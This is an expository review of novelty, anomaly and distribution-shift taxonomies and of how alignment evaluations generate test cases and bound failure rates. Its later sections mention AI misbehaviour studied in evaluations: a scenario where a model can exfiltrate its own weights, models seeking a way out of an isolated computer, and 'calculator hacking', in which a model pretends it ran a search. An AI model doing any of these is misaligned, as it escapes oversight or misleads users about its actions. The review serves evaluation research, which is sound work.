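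More generally, a novelty's level can depend on how someone describes the environment. Molineaux and colleagues report that such choices have moved novelties from one level to another. The read-only directory from the file-summarising example shows how this could affect a safety test, although this application is an unsourced interpretation. If the evaluator's description includes write permission as a property of directories, making one read-only changes a starting value, which is a T-transformation. If, in the description, every save succeeds, the evaluator has to add the property and a new precondition for saving, which are R-transformations. The agent receives the same error message either way. Both versions pass the test for object novelty, although most people would probably say that the effect of an action changed. Level 3 does not apply, because it covers only the actions of other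 agents.

T-SAL also cannot describe what an agent can observe, so it cannot distinguish observable changes from imperceptible ones. Molineaux and colleagues call this a known failing and give the example of a robot that loses its GPS signal. Chadwick and colleagues had to fit sensor faults into the existing levels, and they put a sensor that sends no data under relations and one that sends false data under interactions.

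### The levels as a scale of difficulty

The eight levels run from single things to groups of things to the whole setting. This order also matches the programme's timetable, which introduced the higher levels in later phases. According to Molineaux and colleagues, a higher number does not mean greater difficulty. They kept the word "hierarchy" for historical reasons and say that the levels need not be hierarchically related, although higher levels may call for more sophisticated models of the world.

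A low-level novelty can easily harm a system's performance more than a high-level one. Extra columns on a chessboard are a level 1 novelty, but they would stop a program whose neural network accepts only eight-by-eight boards. An opponent who takes longer over each move is a level 3 novelty and may not harm the program's performance at all. Doctor and colleagues distinguish complexity, which describes the space of possible situations, from difficulty, which is the challenge a specific novelty poses within that space. Chadwick and colleagues similarly say that complexity rises with the level in one sense, but that novelties do not necessarily become harder to detect or adapt to.

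The SAIL-ON teams therefore also graded novelties as easy, medium or hard within each level. For a missile whose range has increased, Chadwick and colleagues propose drawing the new range from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 km for easy, 55 km for medium and 60 km for hard. The standard deviations are 2, 2.5 and 3 km, so the grades overlap, and a range of 53 km could be easy or medium. Some teams avoided this overlap by using uniform distributions or fixed values. Either way, the grades reflect how hard the designers expected each novelty to be. Holder and colleagues report that the programme found no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, partly because difficulty depends so much on the agent.

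*NovPhy* provides results for all eight levels in one game, Angry Birds, in which the player launches birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. The researchers designed one novelty for each level and combined it with five kinds of physical problem, such as making an object roll into a pig or fall on it. They made sure that the novelty affected every solution. Each agent played 40 trials of every combination, each with up to 40 normal tasks followed by 40 changed ones. The 47 human participants, none of them experienced players, had only four changed tasks per trial.

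The table gives the pass rate on the second half of the changed tasks, averaged over the five kinds of problem. DQN is a reinforcement-learning agent that estimates the value of each possible shot. One version stops learning before the change, while the other is told when the change happens and has an extra component for adapting to it.

| Level | Change in the game | Humans | DQN without further learning | DQN with adaptation |
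|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A pig or block has a new colour | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Agents | A fan blows objects to the right | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Actions | Air Turbulence pushes up harder | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| Relations | The slingshot is on the right instead of the left | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Interactions | Round wooden objects become magnetic | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Environments | Gravity points upwards | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
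| Goals | Air Turbulence pushes down instead of up | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Events | A storm starts when the first bird dies | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Performance does not decline steadily from level 1 to level 8 for either humans or agents, and the two groups find different changes hard. Humans did best when the slingshot moved, but all eleven agents failed every one of those tasks. Humans did worst with the magnetic objects, which were among the easiest changes for the adapting agent. That agent scored higher than the humans there, but only with many more attempts, and it did worse over the number of tasks that the humans had.

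The explanations for these scores have little to do with the novelty levels. Humans scored lower where the solution needed a very accurate shot. The adapting agents relied on the testbed's trajectory planner, which calculated shots for the normal game. When the slingshot moved or gravity reversed, the planner was wrong and the agents had no way to correct it. With reversed gravity, the best agent was the one that shot at random, which passed 3 percent of tasks. A planner that could also plan shots from right to left might remove the zero scores for relations without making the agents any better at handling changed relations in general.

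Testing only one novelty per level also limits the results. The object novelty was a change of colour, which barely affected the best shot, so even the agent that had stopped learning passed 65 percent of the tasks. An object with a different weight would also belong to level 1 and might have been much harder. The table is therefore weak evidence about the levels in general.

The level numbers vary between papers, so results are better compared by level name. *NovPhy* lists interactions fourth and relations fifth, the reverse of the order in Holder and colleagues. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses only three of the levels, numbering actions 1, interactions 2 and relations 3. Its Monopoly examples are, respectively, an option to stay in jail for a fee, loans between players, and a rule that owners must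 build evenly across a colour group.

The choice of levels also affects what an agent can report. Thai and colleagues' agent compares the game state with the one it expected. If they differ when no action has taken place, it labels the change a relation novelty. It would give this label to a tax that the bank charges every player every ten turns, whereas the full list would put the tax under environments. An agent can detect a change correctly and still give it a label that means something else to another team.

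### NovGrid and the three forms of open-world learning

The eight levels classify a change by what it affects in the world. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) adds a classification by how the change affects the solution. NovGrid is software for small grid worlds in which an agent typically has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. A barrier novelty makes the best solution longer, such as a door that now needs two keys instead of one. A shortcut novelty makes it shorter, such as a door that no longer needs a key. A delta novelty changes the solution but not its length, such as a door that now needs a different key.

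The scheme also separates novelties in objects from novelties in actions, and changes to a single thing's properties from changes to relations between things. These distinctions bring the total to twelve combinations, which the software covers with eleven ready-made novelties. One of them, a door that changes between locked and unlocked, covers two combinations because locking it creates a barrier and unlocking it creates a shortcut.

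In NovGrid, "action" means nearly the opposite of what it means in SAIL-ON's level 3. It refers to what the agent's own actions do, as when the agent has to give the pick-up command twice before it works. This seems to be the right category for the read-only directory. But NovGrid keeps the agent's mission and reward fixed and leaves the behaviour of other agents to future work, so it has no counterpart to levels 2 and 7.

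Balloch and colleagues tested a standard reinforcement-learning agent on a delta novelty. The agent trained for 500,000 steps in a six-by-six grid with two keys and one door, and then the key that opened the door was switched. Its performance fell to just above a random agent's. After about 300,000 more steps, it levelled off at a reward of 0.8, lower than before the change. The new solution was no longer than the old one, so the length of the best solution predicts difficulty no better than the SAIL-ON level does.

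Shortcuts pose a different measurement problem because an agent can miss one without its success rate falling. If the door is now unlocked, an agent that still fetches the key will reach the goal as reliably as before. To detect this, an evaluator would have to count steps or check whether the agent ever tried the door without the key.

In both schemes, a designer chooses the kinds of change in advance. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) criticises most earlier open-world research for this, arguing that such lists are less suited to open-ended settings.

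*Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* (Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, 2024) classifies forms of open-world learning rather than types of novelty. It distinguishes weak, semi-strong and strong forms, and argues that a fully developed system should be antifragile. An antifragile system withstands adverse events, as a robust one does, but also adapts to them quickly and gets better at handling them. The paper gives the immune system as an example.

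Antifragility needs a different kind of test from the ones above. *NovPhy* returns each agent to its initial state at the start of every trial, which keeps the trials independent but prevents an agent from using what it learned from one novelty on the next. To test for antifragility, an evaluator would have to let the agent keep its experience through a series of different novelties and measure whether it recovers faster from the later ones.

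## How anomaly and out-of-distribution detection classify the unfamiliar

The SAIL-ON levels describe changes to the world in which an agent acts. Anomaly detection and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection instead classify unfamiliar data, such as bank transactions or photographs, by how it departs from the usual pattern. Alignment researchers have borrowed some of this vocabulary, especially the term "out-of-distribution".

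### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation x for which p⁺(x) ≤ τ. Here τ is a small threshold and p⁺(x) is the density of normal data at x, which is roughly how common values near x are when nothing is wrong. Surveys usually distinguish three types of anomaly, a division that *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) traces partly to *Anomaly Detection* by Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009).

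A point anomaly is a single observation that is unusual on its own. If a bank customer's withdrawals are almost always between $20 and $500, a withdrawal of $9,000 is a point anomaly.

A contextual anomaly is a value that may be common overall but is rare in its context. The relevant density is p⁺(x|t), where t is the context, such as the season. *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020) gives the example of 35 °C in Germany, which is normal in summer and anomalous in winter. A detector that pooled the whole year's readings would classify 35 °C in January as normal.

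A collective anomaly is a group of observations that are rare together, even if each is normal. In an example from the same survey, a customer withdraws $500 every day for a week. If the customer normally does this on one day in ten, and the days are independent, the chance of seven such days in a row is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million.

An anomaly's type can depend on how the analyst records the data. *A Typology of Data Anomalies* (2021) discusses a series that jumps to a new level. Suppose a tank's temperature normally drifts slowly between 20 and 30 °C, and the latest readings are 20, 21, 20, 30, 29 and 30. No reading is unusual on its own, so the jump is a collective anomaly. If the analyst instead records the change from each reading to the next, the series becomes 1, −1, 10, −1 and 1, and the 10 is a simple point anomaly.

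The loaded die that showed a six in 30 of 60 throws is a harder case. A fair die would produce that exact sequence with probability (1/6)⁶⁰, the same as any other sequence of 60 throws. The sequence becomes an anomaly only if the analyst counts the sixes, because a fair die produces 30 or more in about three of every billion sets of 60 throws.

Definitions also vary between authors. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) reports that some use "contextual" for short segments of neighbouring points, while others use it for points that recur with the seasons. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) notes that some researchers merge contextual and collective anomalies into one category.

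Some works also distinguish anomalies, outliers and novelties, which Ruff and colleagues illustrate with cats. Among cats, a dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution. A LaPerm, a rare breed, is an outlier because it is an unlikely case from the same distribution. A new breed is a novelty because the population of cats has changed. Ruff and colleagues then drop the distinction because essentially the same methods detect all three. In open-world terms, the LaPerm would be an instance novelty and the dog a class novelty, but a detector based on low density could flag both in the same way.

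### Covariate and semantic shift

OOD detection usually concerns pairs of an input x, such as a photograph of a moth, and a label y, such as the moth's species. The distribution of pairs is p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), where p(x) describes how often each kind of photograph occurs and p(y|x) is the probability of each species given the photograph. The overall share of each species is p(y).

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the labels keep their meaning. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines it as a change in p(x) that leaves p(y|x) the same. For example, a new camera might blur the photographs without changing which species of moth each one shows. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a shift in p(x) alone, with p(y) unchanged. The camera example meets both definitions if the species appear in the same proportions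 as before.

Semantic shift is the appearance of new classes, so p(y) rises from zero for at least one label. As Yang and colleagues point out, this also changes p(x), because the data now include photographs of new species. The shift can also change p(y|x) for familiar-looking inputs if a new species closely resembles an old one. Suppose every training photograph with a certain wing pattern shows species A. In use, for every 100 photographs of A with this pattern, there are 50 of a look-alike, species C. The probability that a photograph with this pattern shows A drops from 1 to 100/150, or two thirds, although the photographs look familiar.

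Two other changes fit neither definition. The proportions of existing classes can change, as when A's share of the photographs falls from 70 to 30 percent and B's rises from 30 to 70 percent. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* treats this separately as label shift. The correct labels can also change, as when taxonomists decide that one form of A belongs to species B. Photographs of that form then need a new label, so p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same. Researchers often call this concept shift, and a detector cannot find it by examining the inputs alone.

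*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as independent axes, so an image can shift along either or both. Researchers disagree about which axis makes an image out-of-distribution. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution if "dog" is a known class, because a good classifier should still recognise it. But in the branch that Yang and colleagues call sensory anomaly detection, which includes checking products for defects, the detector should find covariate shift. Zhu and colleagues warn that detectors may wrongly reject images of familiar classes from a new domain. Zhang and colleagues found that accepting such images while rejecting new classes was a significant challenge for every method they tested.

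### Near and far OOD

Out-of-distribution (OOD) cases are called near if they resemble the familiar data and far if they don't. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, birds and trucks. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark for it, the near group shows other objects, such as apples and bottles, while the far group consists of digits, textures and scenes. The benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), describes the near sets as having only semantic shift (new classes) and the far sets as also having obvious covariate shift (a change in style). A detector can therefore reject a far image because of its style, without identifying the object as new.

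OOD images closer in meaning to the training classes are not always harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues tested a standard baseline that treats an image as unfamiliar if the classifier's highest class probability is low. On CIFAR-100, it ranked an OOD image as more unfamiliar than a familiar one 80 percent of the time for near images and 78 percent for far ones. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too many and too diverse to sort other images clearly by meaning, so the researchers grouped its OOD sets by how hard they were to detect. One method scored 78 percent on the near group and 96 percent on the far group, partly because the groups were based on difficulty.

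Other benchmarks use more grades. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), a software library for classifying text, has four. From nearest to farthest, they are unseen classes within a familiar broad category, classes from other categories, texts from a different dataset, and gibberish. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) adds a "farther" grade for object detection. It grades OOD images as near or far relative to a general photograph collection, but calls them "farther" when it compares them with BDD, a collection of driving scenes. These grades therefore mean little unless the reference data are named.

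### Corner cases in automated driving

Engineers of self-driving cars call a rare or critical situation a "corner case". In 2020, a group at Technische Universität Braunschweig and Volkswagen sorted them into five levels. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) restated the scheme with more examples.

| Level | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
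| Pixel | Local and global outliers | Dead pixels; glare from a setting sun |
| Domain | Domain shift | Heavy snow; driving on the left in Britain |
| Object | Single-point anomaly | A bear on a residential street |
| Scene | Contextual and collective anomalies | A fallen tree on the road; a demonstration |
| Scenario | Risky, novel and anomalous scenarios | Overtaking a cyclist; joining a motorway for the first time; a person stepping out from behind a trailer |

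In theory, the levels run from least to most complex to detect. A scenario unfolds over a sequence of images, while the other levels concern single images. Scenario types depend on danger as well as familiarity. A risky scenario is familiar but could lead to a collision, a novel one is unfamiliar but harmless, and an anomalous one is unfamiliar and dangerous.

Driving on the left does not fit the domain level well, because crossing from France to Britain mainly changes the rule that drivers follow, whereas snow changes how a street looks. A self-driving car could identify every object on a British road correctly and still drive on the wrong side.

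Heidecker and colleagues revised the scheme in 2021. According to *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021), the revision groups the levels into sensor, content and temporal layers. It also adds a method layer for cases where a model reaches its limits, for example because its training data were incomplete. A bear on the road is an object-level case for any car, but it belongs to the method layer only if the car's model fails on it. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) uses the revised levels, which split pixel cases into hardware faults, such as a broken lens, and physical ones, such as dirt on the lens. The revised levels also cover lidar and radar.

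Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object to defining corner cases by example. They note that one earlier paper listed traffic jams as anomalies, although BMW and Daimler have automated systems that operate only in traffic jams. They instead define an observation x with label y as a corner case if p(x, y) is close to zero in the training data. Fog therefore stops being a corner case once the training data include enough of it. They treat pixel and domain cases as covariate shifts and object cases as semantic shifts. Scene cases are mostly semantic shifts too, though a known object in an odd place is not a corner case for a model that ignores location. Scenarios fit this division only partly, because some require a change in behaviour, such as slowing down near parked cars in case a child runs out.

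They also added artificial fog to street images. Their detector ranked a lightly fogged image as more unfamiliar than a clear one only 68 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for dense fog. Light fog also did less harm to models that label the parts of a scene. For the better of the two models tested, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 76 percent in light fog and 68 percent in dense fog. So the shifts the detector missed were mostly the less damaging ones. This result does not extend to a look-alike species or a hidden child, where the image can look normal but the mistake can be serious.

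Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ExceptionDrive*, argue that sorting hazards by object or appearance is not enough for testing planners, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path. A planner may need to stop for a vehicle that blocks the lane, give way to the same vehicle if it is crossing an intersection, or steer around it if there is room. They therefore defined 21 tasks in six families, such as lane blockage and intersection conflict, each with its own safety constraints and acceptable responses. They used an image editor to insert hazards into real street scenes, changing the rest of each scene as little as possible, and produced 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes.

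Seven planners chose paths that entered the hazard or no-go area in 78 to 92 percent of the edited scenes. The test scores a planned path without simulating the rest of the drive, so these figures are not crash rates. The six families add information about what the car should do but do not change how it responds to its controls. Dietterich's conference talk *AI in Open Worlds* (2024) lists a flat tyre and the loss of power steering as changes in system dynamics, alongside new diseases and new objects. The anomaly detectors it reviews mostly look for new categories.

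### Where the schemes meet the four kinds of novelty

The placements below are an unsourced interpretation.

| Scheme | New case of a familiar kind | New kind of object, tool or agent | Changed dynamics | Changed goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, contextual and collective anomalies | Only if the case is rare | Often a point anomaly | Only through unusual data that result from the change | Only through unusual behaviour that results from the change |
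| Covariate and semantic shift | No shift | Semantic shift | No direct counterpart | No direct counterpart; concept shift is closest |
| Near and far OOD | Neither | Grades how much the new kind resembles familiar ones | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Driving corner cases | Risky scenario | Object level | Left-hand traffic, under the domain level; nothing for the car's own controls | Only through other road users' behaviour |

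The four kinds of novelty also have no obvious place for a foggy photograph of a known street. It does not come from the same generator as the clear photographs, but it contains no new kind of object, and neither the dynamics nor anybody's goal has changed. In Boult and colleagues' framework, the fog would count as a change in the world or in the sensors that affects the observations.

Dynamics are hard to express because they concern what follows an action. Their natural description is p(s′|s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the current state s and the action a. A detector that receives only the meeting notes and the request has no information about a or s′. An engineer could include both by recording each state, action and result together. After 1,000 successful saves, a save that produced a read-only error would then be a point anomaly. But the agent would have to attempt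 the save before the detector could flag it, and a change the agent couldn't perceive would still produce a normal record.

For goals, x can be everything the agent receives and y the output the requester wants. If the requester announces a change of goal, the announcement is part of x, so the rule linking x to y can stay the same. An unannounced change is a concept shift, because the same notes and request now call for a different output.

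### "Out-of-distribution" in alignment papers

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) use "out-of-distribution" for datasets other than those used in training. They applied several alignment methods to LLaMA-7B, a small language model. Their in-distribution test used AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Their out-of-distribution tests used a second set of general instructions, a set of sequential instructions and a summarisation dataset. For safety, they trained on harmful requests from one dataset and tested on that dataset and two others.

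An answer passed if a larger model judged it at least as good as a reference answer. The generalisation gap is the in-distribution pass rate minus the out-of-distribution pass rate.

The paper does not classify these changes as covariate or semantic, but most look like covariate shift, because the requests come from other sources while the standard for a good answer is supposed to stay the same. Summarisation is closer to a new class of task, although a set of general instructions may already include some of it. The two sets of general instructions probably overlap too much to meet Zhang and colleagues' formal definition of OOD, which requires nearly all of the new data to fall where the reference data have almost no probability.

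The gap can also reflect a difference in the reference answers. For the two OOD safety sets, Janiak and colleagues had a larger model write the references and then corrected them by hand, whereas the in-distribution references came from the original dataset. A model could therefore score lower on the OOD sets because its answers were compared with stronger references, even if it handled the new questions equally well.

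In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) studied whether earlier training can limit what a model learns from harmful examples. They first trained a model on documents that associate unsafe behaviour with an invented marker. They then trained it to give risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the marker in its instructions, and tested it without the marker. Their in-distribution test uses 280 new questions generated by the same process as the risky-advice data, so it tests instance novelty. They call six other evaluations "out-of-distribution", including a set of 313 forbidden requests, repeated questions about the model's goals, and a customer-service scenario in which the model can copy out its own weights in return for running a malicious database command.

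Earlier training on one mixture of documents reduced misaligned answers from 49 to 21 percent in-distribution and from 41 to 17 percent out-of-distribution, compared with a model that had the same instructions but not that training. The out-of-distribution tests change the topic and format of the questions but not the idea that harmful conduct is wrong, so they too mainly involve covariate shift. The customer-service scenario arguably adds class novelty, because it offers a kind of action absent from the advice data. As O'Brien and colleagues describe them, none of the six tests includes a familiar action that stops working or a user whose wishes change without notice.

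"Out-of-distribution" here means outside the distribution of the risky-advice data. The model had also learned from a much larger body of text and 200,000 other conversations, which may have included similar questions. Even the in-distribution test involved a covariate shift for the treated model, because its instructions no longer contained the marker. This shift mattered, because instructions similar in meaning to the training ones made misaligned answers more common even without the marker.

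## New cases from the same generator

Instance novelty, which O'Brien and colleagues tested with their 280 new questions, is the mildest of the four kinds of novelty, but much of the statistical evidence in alignment evaluation depends on it. An evaluator tests a model on many cases from one generator and uses the results to estimate how the model would behave on cases the generator has yet to produce. Standard statistics bound the estimate's likely error, as long as the new cases come from the same generator.

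### New draws, changed frequencies and cases outside the support

Let p(x) be the probability that a generator produces case x, and let D be the set of familiar cases. A case is an instance novelty if it is a fresh draw from p and is not in D. Inspecting a single case can't confirm this, because the definition depends on the case's source as well as its content. It also depends on the choice of D, since a newly written test question is absent from every earlier test, but the model may have seen a nearly identical question in training.

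Suppose the generator is a company's store of meeting-note files. An agent summarises the files for the whole office, and 1 percent of them discuss a named employee's performance. The next file to arrive under the same conditions is a new draw from the same distribution.

Now the company reorganises, and 20 percent of new files discuss somebody's performance. The store could already produce such files, so the support is the same, but the frequencies have changed. Each file alone looks like an instance novelty, but together the files come from a different generator. If the agent reveals private details in 5 percent of its summaries of these files and in no others, its overall failure rate rises from 0.05 percent to 1 percent, even though the agent has not changed.

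The raw output of a laboratory instrument is outside the support, because p(x) = 0 for such a file.

An evaluator who knows the new frequencies, q(x), can correct for them without running new tests by weighting each old result by q(x)/p(x). After the reorganisation, a file about performance has a weight of 0.20/0.01 = 20, and any other file 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. This correction is impossible for the instrument's output, because p(x) is zero and the evaluator has no old result to weight.

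### How evaluators generate test cases

Before releasing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, Anthropic ran an automated behavioural audit. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the audit starts from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand. An investigator model, with the same role as Petri's auditor, turns each description into a simulated situation, and a judge model scores the result on several dozen dimensions. Two investigators, Claude Mythos 5 and a version of it without safeguards, each explore every conversation scenario once, for a total of about 4,100 sessions.

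The investigator can also insert earlier replies in the tested model's name, or rewind the conversation and try again, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. Some sessions give the model real tools on an isolated computer, and a few continue real work sessions from inside Anthropic. Anthropic uses these real work sessions sparingly because they can tie the results too closely to one situation, and because a transcript from one model is not typical of what another would produce.

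The people who write the descriptions decide how often each kind of situation occurs, and they deliberately favour revealing or dangerous ones. The judge also scores every transcript on nearly every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance receives a score for harmful sexual content. Adding a hundred finance scenarios would lower the average for sexual content even if the model did not change. For this reason, Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models.

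Anthropic also lists situations that the audit covers only a little or imitates imperfectly. Most sessions are in English, few are very long, and the investigator has to play any other AI agents in the scenario. The audit also has limited coverage of tasks that a model can't complete without breaking out of the isolated computer, although models sometimes look for a way out when given such a task.

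Petrova and Burden (2026) used several methods to generate the 904 scenarios in *Pressure Reveals Character*. They used Bloom, an open-source tool in which a model analyses a written specification of a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and then produces many different scenario descriptions that might elicit it. They used Petri for open probing, in which the auditor looks for concerning behaviour as it goes. They also wrote scenarios by hand, based on documented incidents and on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

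Bloom places one chosen failure in many settings. Petri can find a failure that nobody specified, but its conversations tend to concentrate on whatever the auditor chooses to pursue. Petrova and Burden had people review all the machine-generated scenarios for realism, difficulty and fit with the intended behaviour. This review is in effect part of the generator, because it determines which cases can appear in the suite.

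The suite covers 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting human correction and shutdown) and scheming. Each scenario specifies a situation, a simulated user's messages, and criteria for passing and failing. In one, a user defends a flawed business plan by mentioning experience with a startup accelerator. The model passes if it maintains its criticism and fails if it drops it because of the credential, without new evidence. Some messages are conditional. For example, the user may escalate only if a referee model finds weakness in the first reply, so the same scenario can produce conversations of different lengths with different models.

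Human raters gave a sample of 100 scenarios an average of 4.10 out of 5 for realism. Plausibility, the likelihood of such a conversation in real use, averaged 3.86. Petrova and Burden attribute the lower figure to adversarial scenarios, such as attempts to bypass safeguards, which they included on purpose. Even if each scenario is plausible, the suite can contain different kinds of conversation in very different proportions from real use. The pass rates, which ranged from 43 to 90 percent across 24 models, therefore do not estimate how often the models behave well in deployment.

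### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation takes its cases from real use. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the method as an addition to targeted tests and red-teaming. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the technical account in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

To forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4, the researchers chose user messages at random from recent conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2, after removing identifying information. They cut off each conversation after the chosen message and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Automated graders checked these replies for 20 types of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of replies showing each type was the forecast of its rate after release. A separate automated audit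 looks for types that are not on the list. Once GPT-5.4 was released, the same graders checked its real replies so the researchers could compare the forecasts with the actual rates.

Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs from three releases. The rates ranged from about one to more than 100 per 100,000 replies, so a method that only separated common misbehaviours from rare ones would also produce a high correlation.

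A harder test is to compare the forecasts with the assumption that rates will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the simulation was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 types, but its average score was no better. The simulation was more useful for the 11 types whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and was more accurate than the assumption for eight of them. The researchers revised the forecasts after the model's release, but before looking at the real rates.

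The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes in disallowed content across the releases, while prompts that had previously provoked misbehaviour correctly predicted only seven. This supports using representative conversations to estimate rates, though provocative prompts are still useful for finding failures that random conversations rarely trigger.

The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the source of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own deployment. Because these conversations matched the real mix, the remaining error had to come from differences between the simulated and real environments.

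These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they have since corrected. With a perfect copy of the environment, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5, which suggests that the frequencies of conversations changed only moderately between these releases. Rates still varied within a single deployment, often by more than between adjacent ones, though updates to the model's instructions may explain some of this.

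Using real conversations also makes tests harder to recognize. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified only about 5 percent of simulated cases as tests, roughly the same share as for real use, compared with 99 to 100 percent for traditional evaluations.

A replayed conversation stops after the new model's first reply, so it doesn't show how the user would react or what the model would do next. A new model may also have tools its predecessor lacked, or attract users with new purposes, and old conversations may not include these tools or purposes. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden change in the tools and actions available to a model.

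The main study also excluded some existing uses: ChatGPT Enterprise, the programming tool Codex, access through other software, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. A request to summarise attached meeting notes would therefore be outside the support, even though it is among the most ordinary requests.

Agents are harder to replay because they may make hundreds of tool calls, each affecting the next. For about 120,000 internal Codex sessions, OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' responses. This model had access to the original session, the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. OpenAI then used a third model to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The rate was 11.6 percent when the simulator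 had none of these resources.

The tool simulator can reproduce failures from the original session, such as a lost connection. A read-only directory could therefore appear in the test if an earlier user had encountered one. Otherwise, it would appear only if the simulator generated one on its own.

Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tested WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI had reason to expect poor results, because people who volunteer their chats may avoid sensitive topics and AI use has changed since then. Forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. This is accurate enough to roughly rank failures by how common they are, but WildChat provides little information about uses that did not exist in 2024.

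### What a record without failures supports

Suppose a particular failure, such as a false report that a file has been saved, never occurs in n test cases. If the true failure rate is r and the cases are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

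The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. If the true rate were above the bound, the test would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time.

*Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of an earlier version of Anthropic's audit, reports 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 handwritten descriptions. If all 2,300 were independent and none contained the failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/2,300, or 0.13 percent. A model that failed at that rate, about once in 770 sessions, could plausibly complete all 2,300 without failing, yet it would fail about 1,300 times in a million similar sessions.

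But two sessions from the same description are unlikely to be independent. Let c be the probability that one session fails given that the other does. The probability that at least one of the two fails is then 2r − cr, or (2 − c)r. The 1,150 pairs therefore provide as much evidence as about 1,150 × (2 − c) independent sessions. The table shows how the bound depends on c.

| Assumption about the 2,300 clean sessions | Equivalent independent sessions | 95 percent upper bound |
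|---|---|---|
| All are independent | 2,300 | 0.13% |
| If one of a pair fails, the other fails half the time | 1,725 | 0.17% |
| Both sessions of a pair always have the same result | 1,150 | 0.26% |
| The descriptions cover 100 themes, and all sessions on a theme have the same result | 100 | 3% |

Running two sessions per scenario at most doubles the bound. Similarity between the scenarios can raise it much more, as the last row shows, because a small team may return to the same ideas while writing a thousand descriptions. The dozens of conversations within one session also can't count as separate cases, since the investigator may choose each one in response to those before it. For the newer audit, with about 4,100 sessions and 2,100 descriptions, the bound would be between 0.07 and 0.14 percent if sessions were dependent only when they shared a description.

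The formula also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only 70 percent of them, the bound for 2,300 independent sessions rises from 0.13 to 0.19 percent. Petrova and Burden compared their judge with human raters on 50 scenarios, 30 of them borderline. The judge's verdict of pass, fail or borderline matched the raters' verdict 70 percent of the time.

The upper bound on a model's failure rate can be low for a whole suite but high for part of it. Petrova and Burden's 904 scenarios average 24 for each of the 37 behaviours. A model with no failures in 24 independent cases could still have a failure rate of about 12 percent for that behaviour. In their factor analysis, models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others, which may provide some indirect reassurance.

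The same problem affects the company that reorganises. Suppose its agent summarises 3,000 files without revealing private details, and 30 of those files discuss somebody's performance. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 percent for files in the old proportions, but almost 10 percent for files about performance. If the reorganisation raises the share of performance files to a fifth, the overall failure rate could be about 2 percent, 20 times the original bound.

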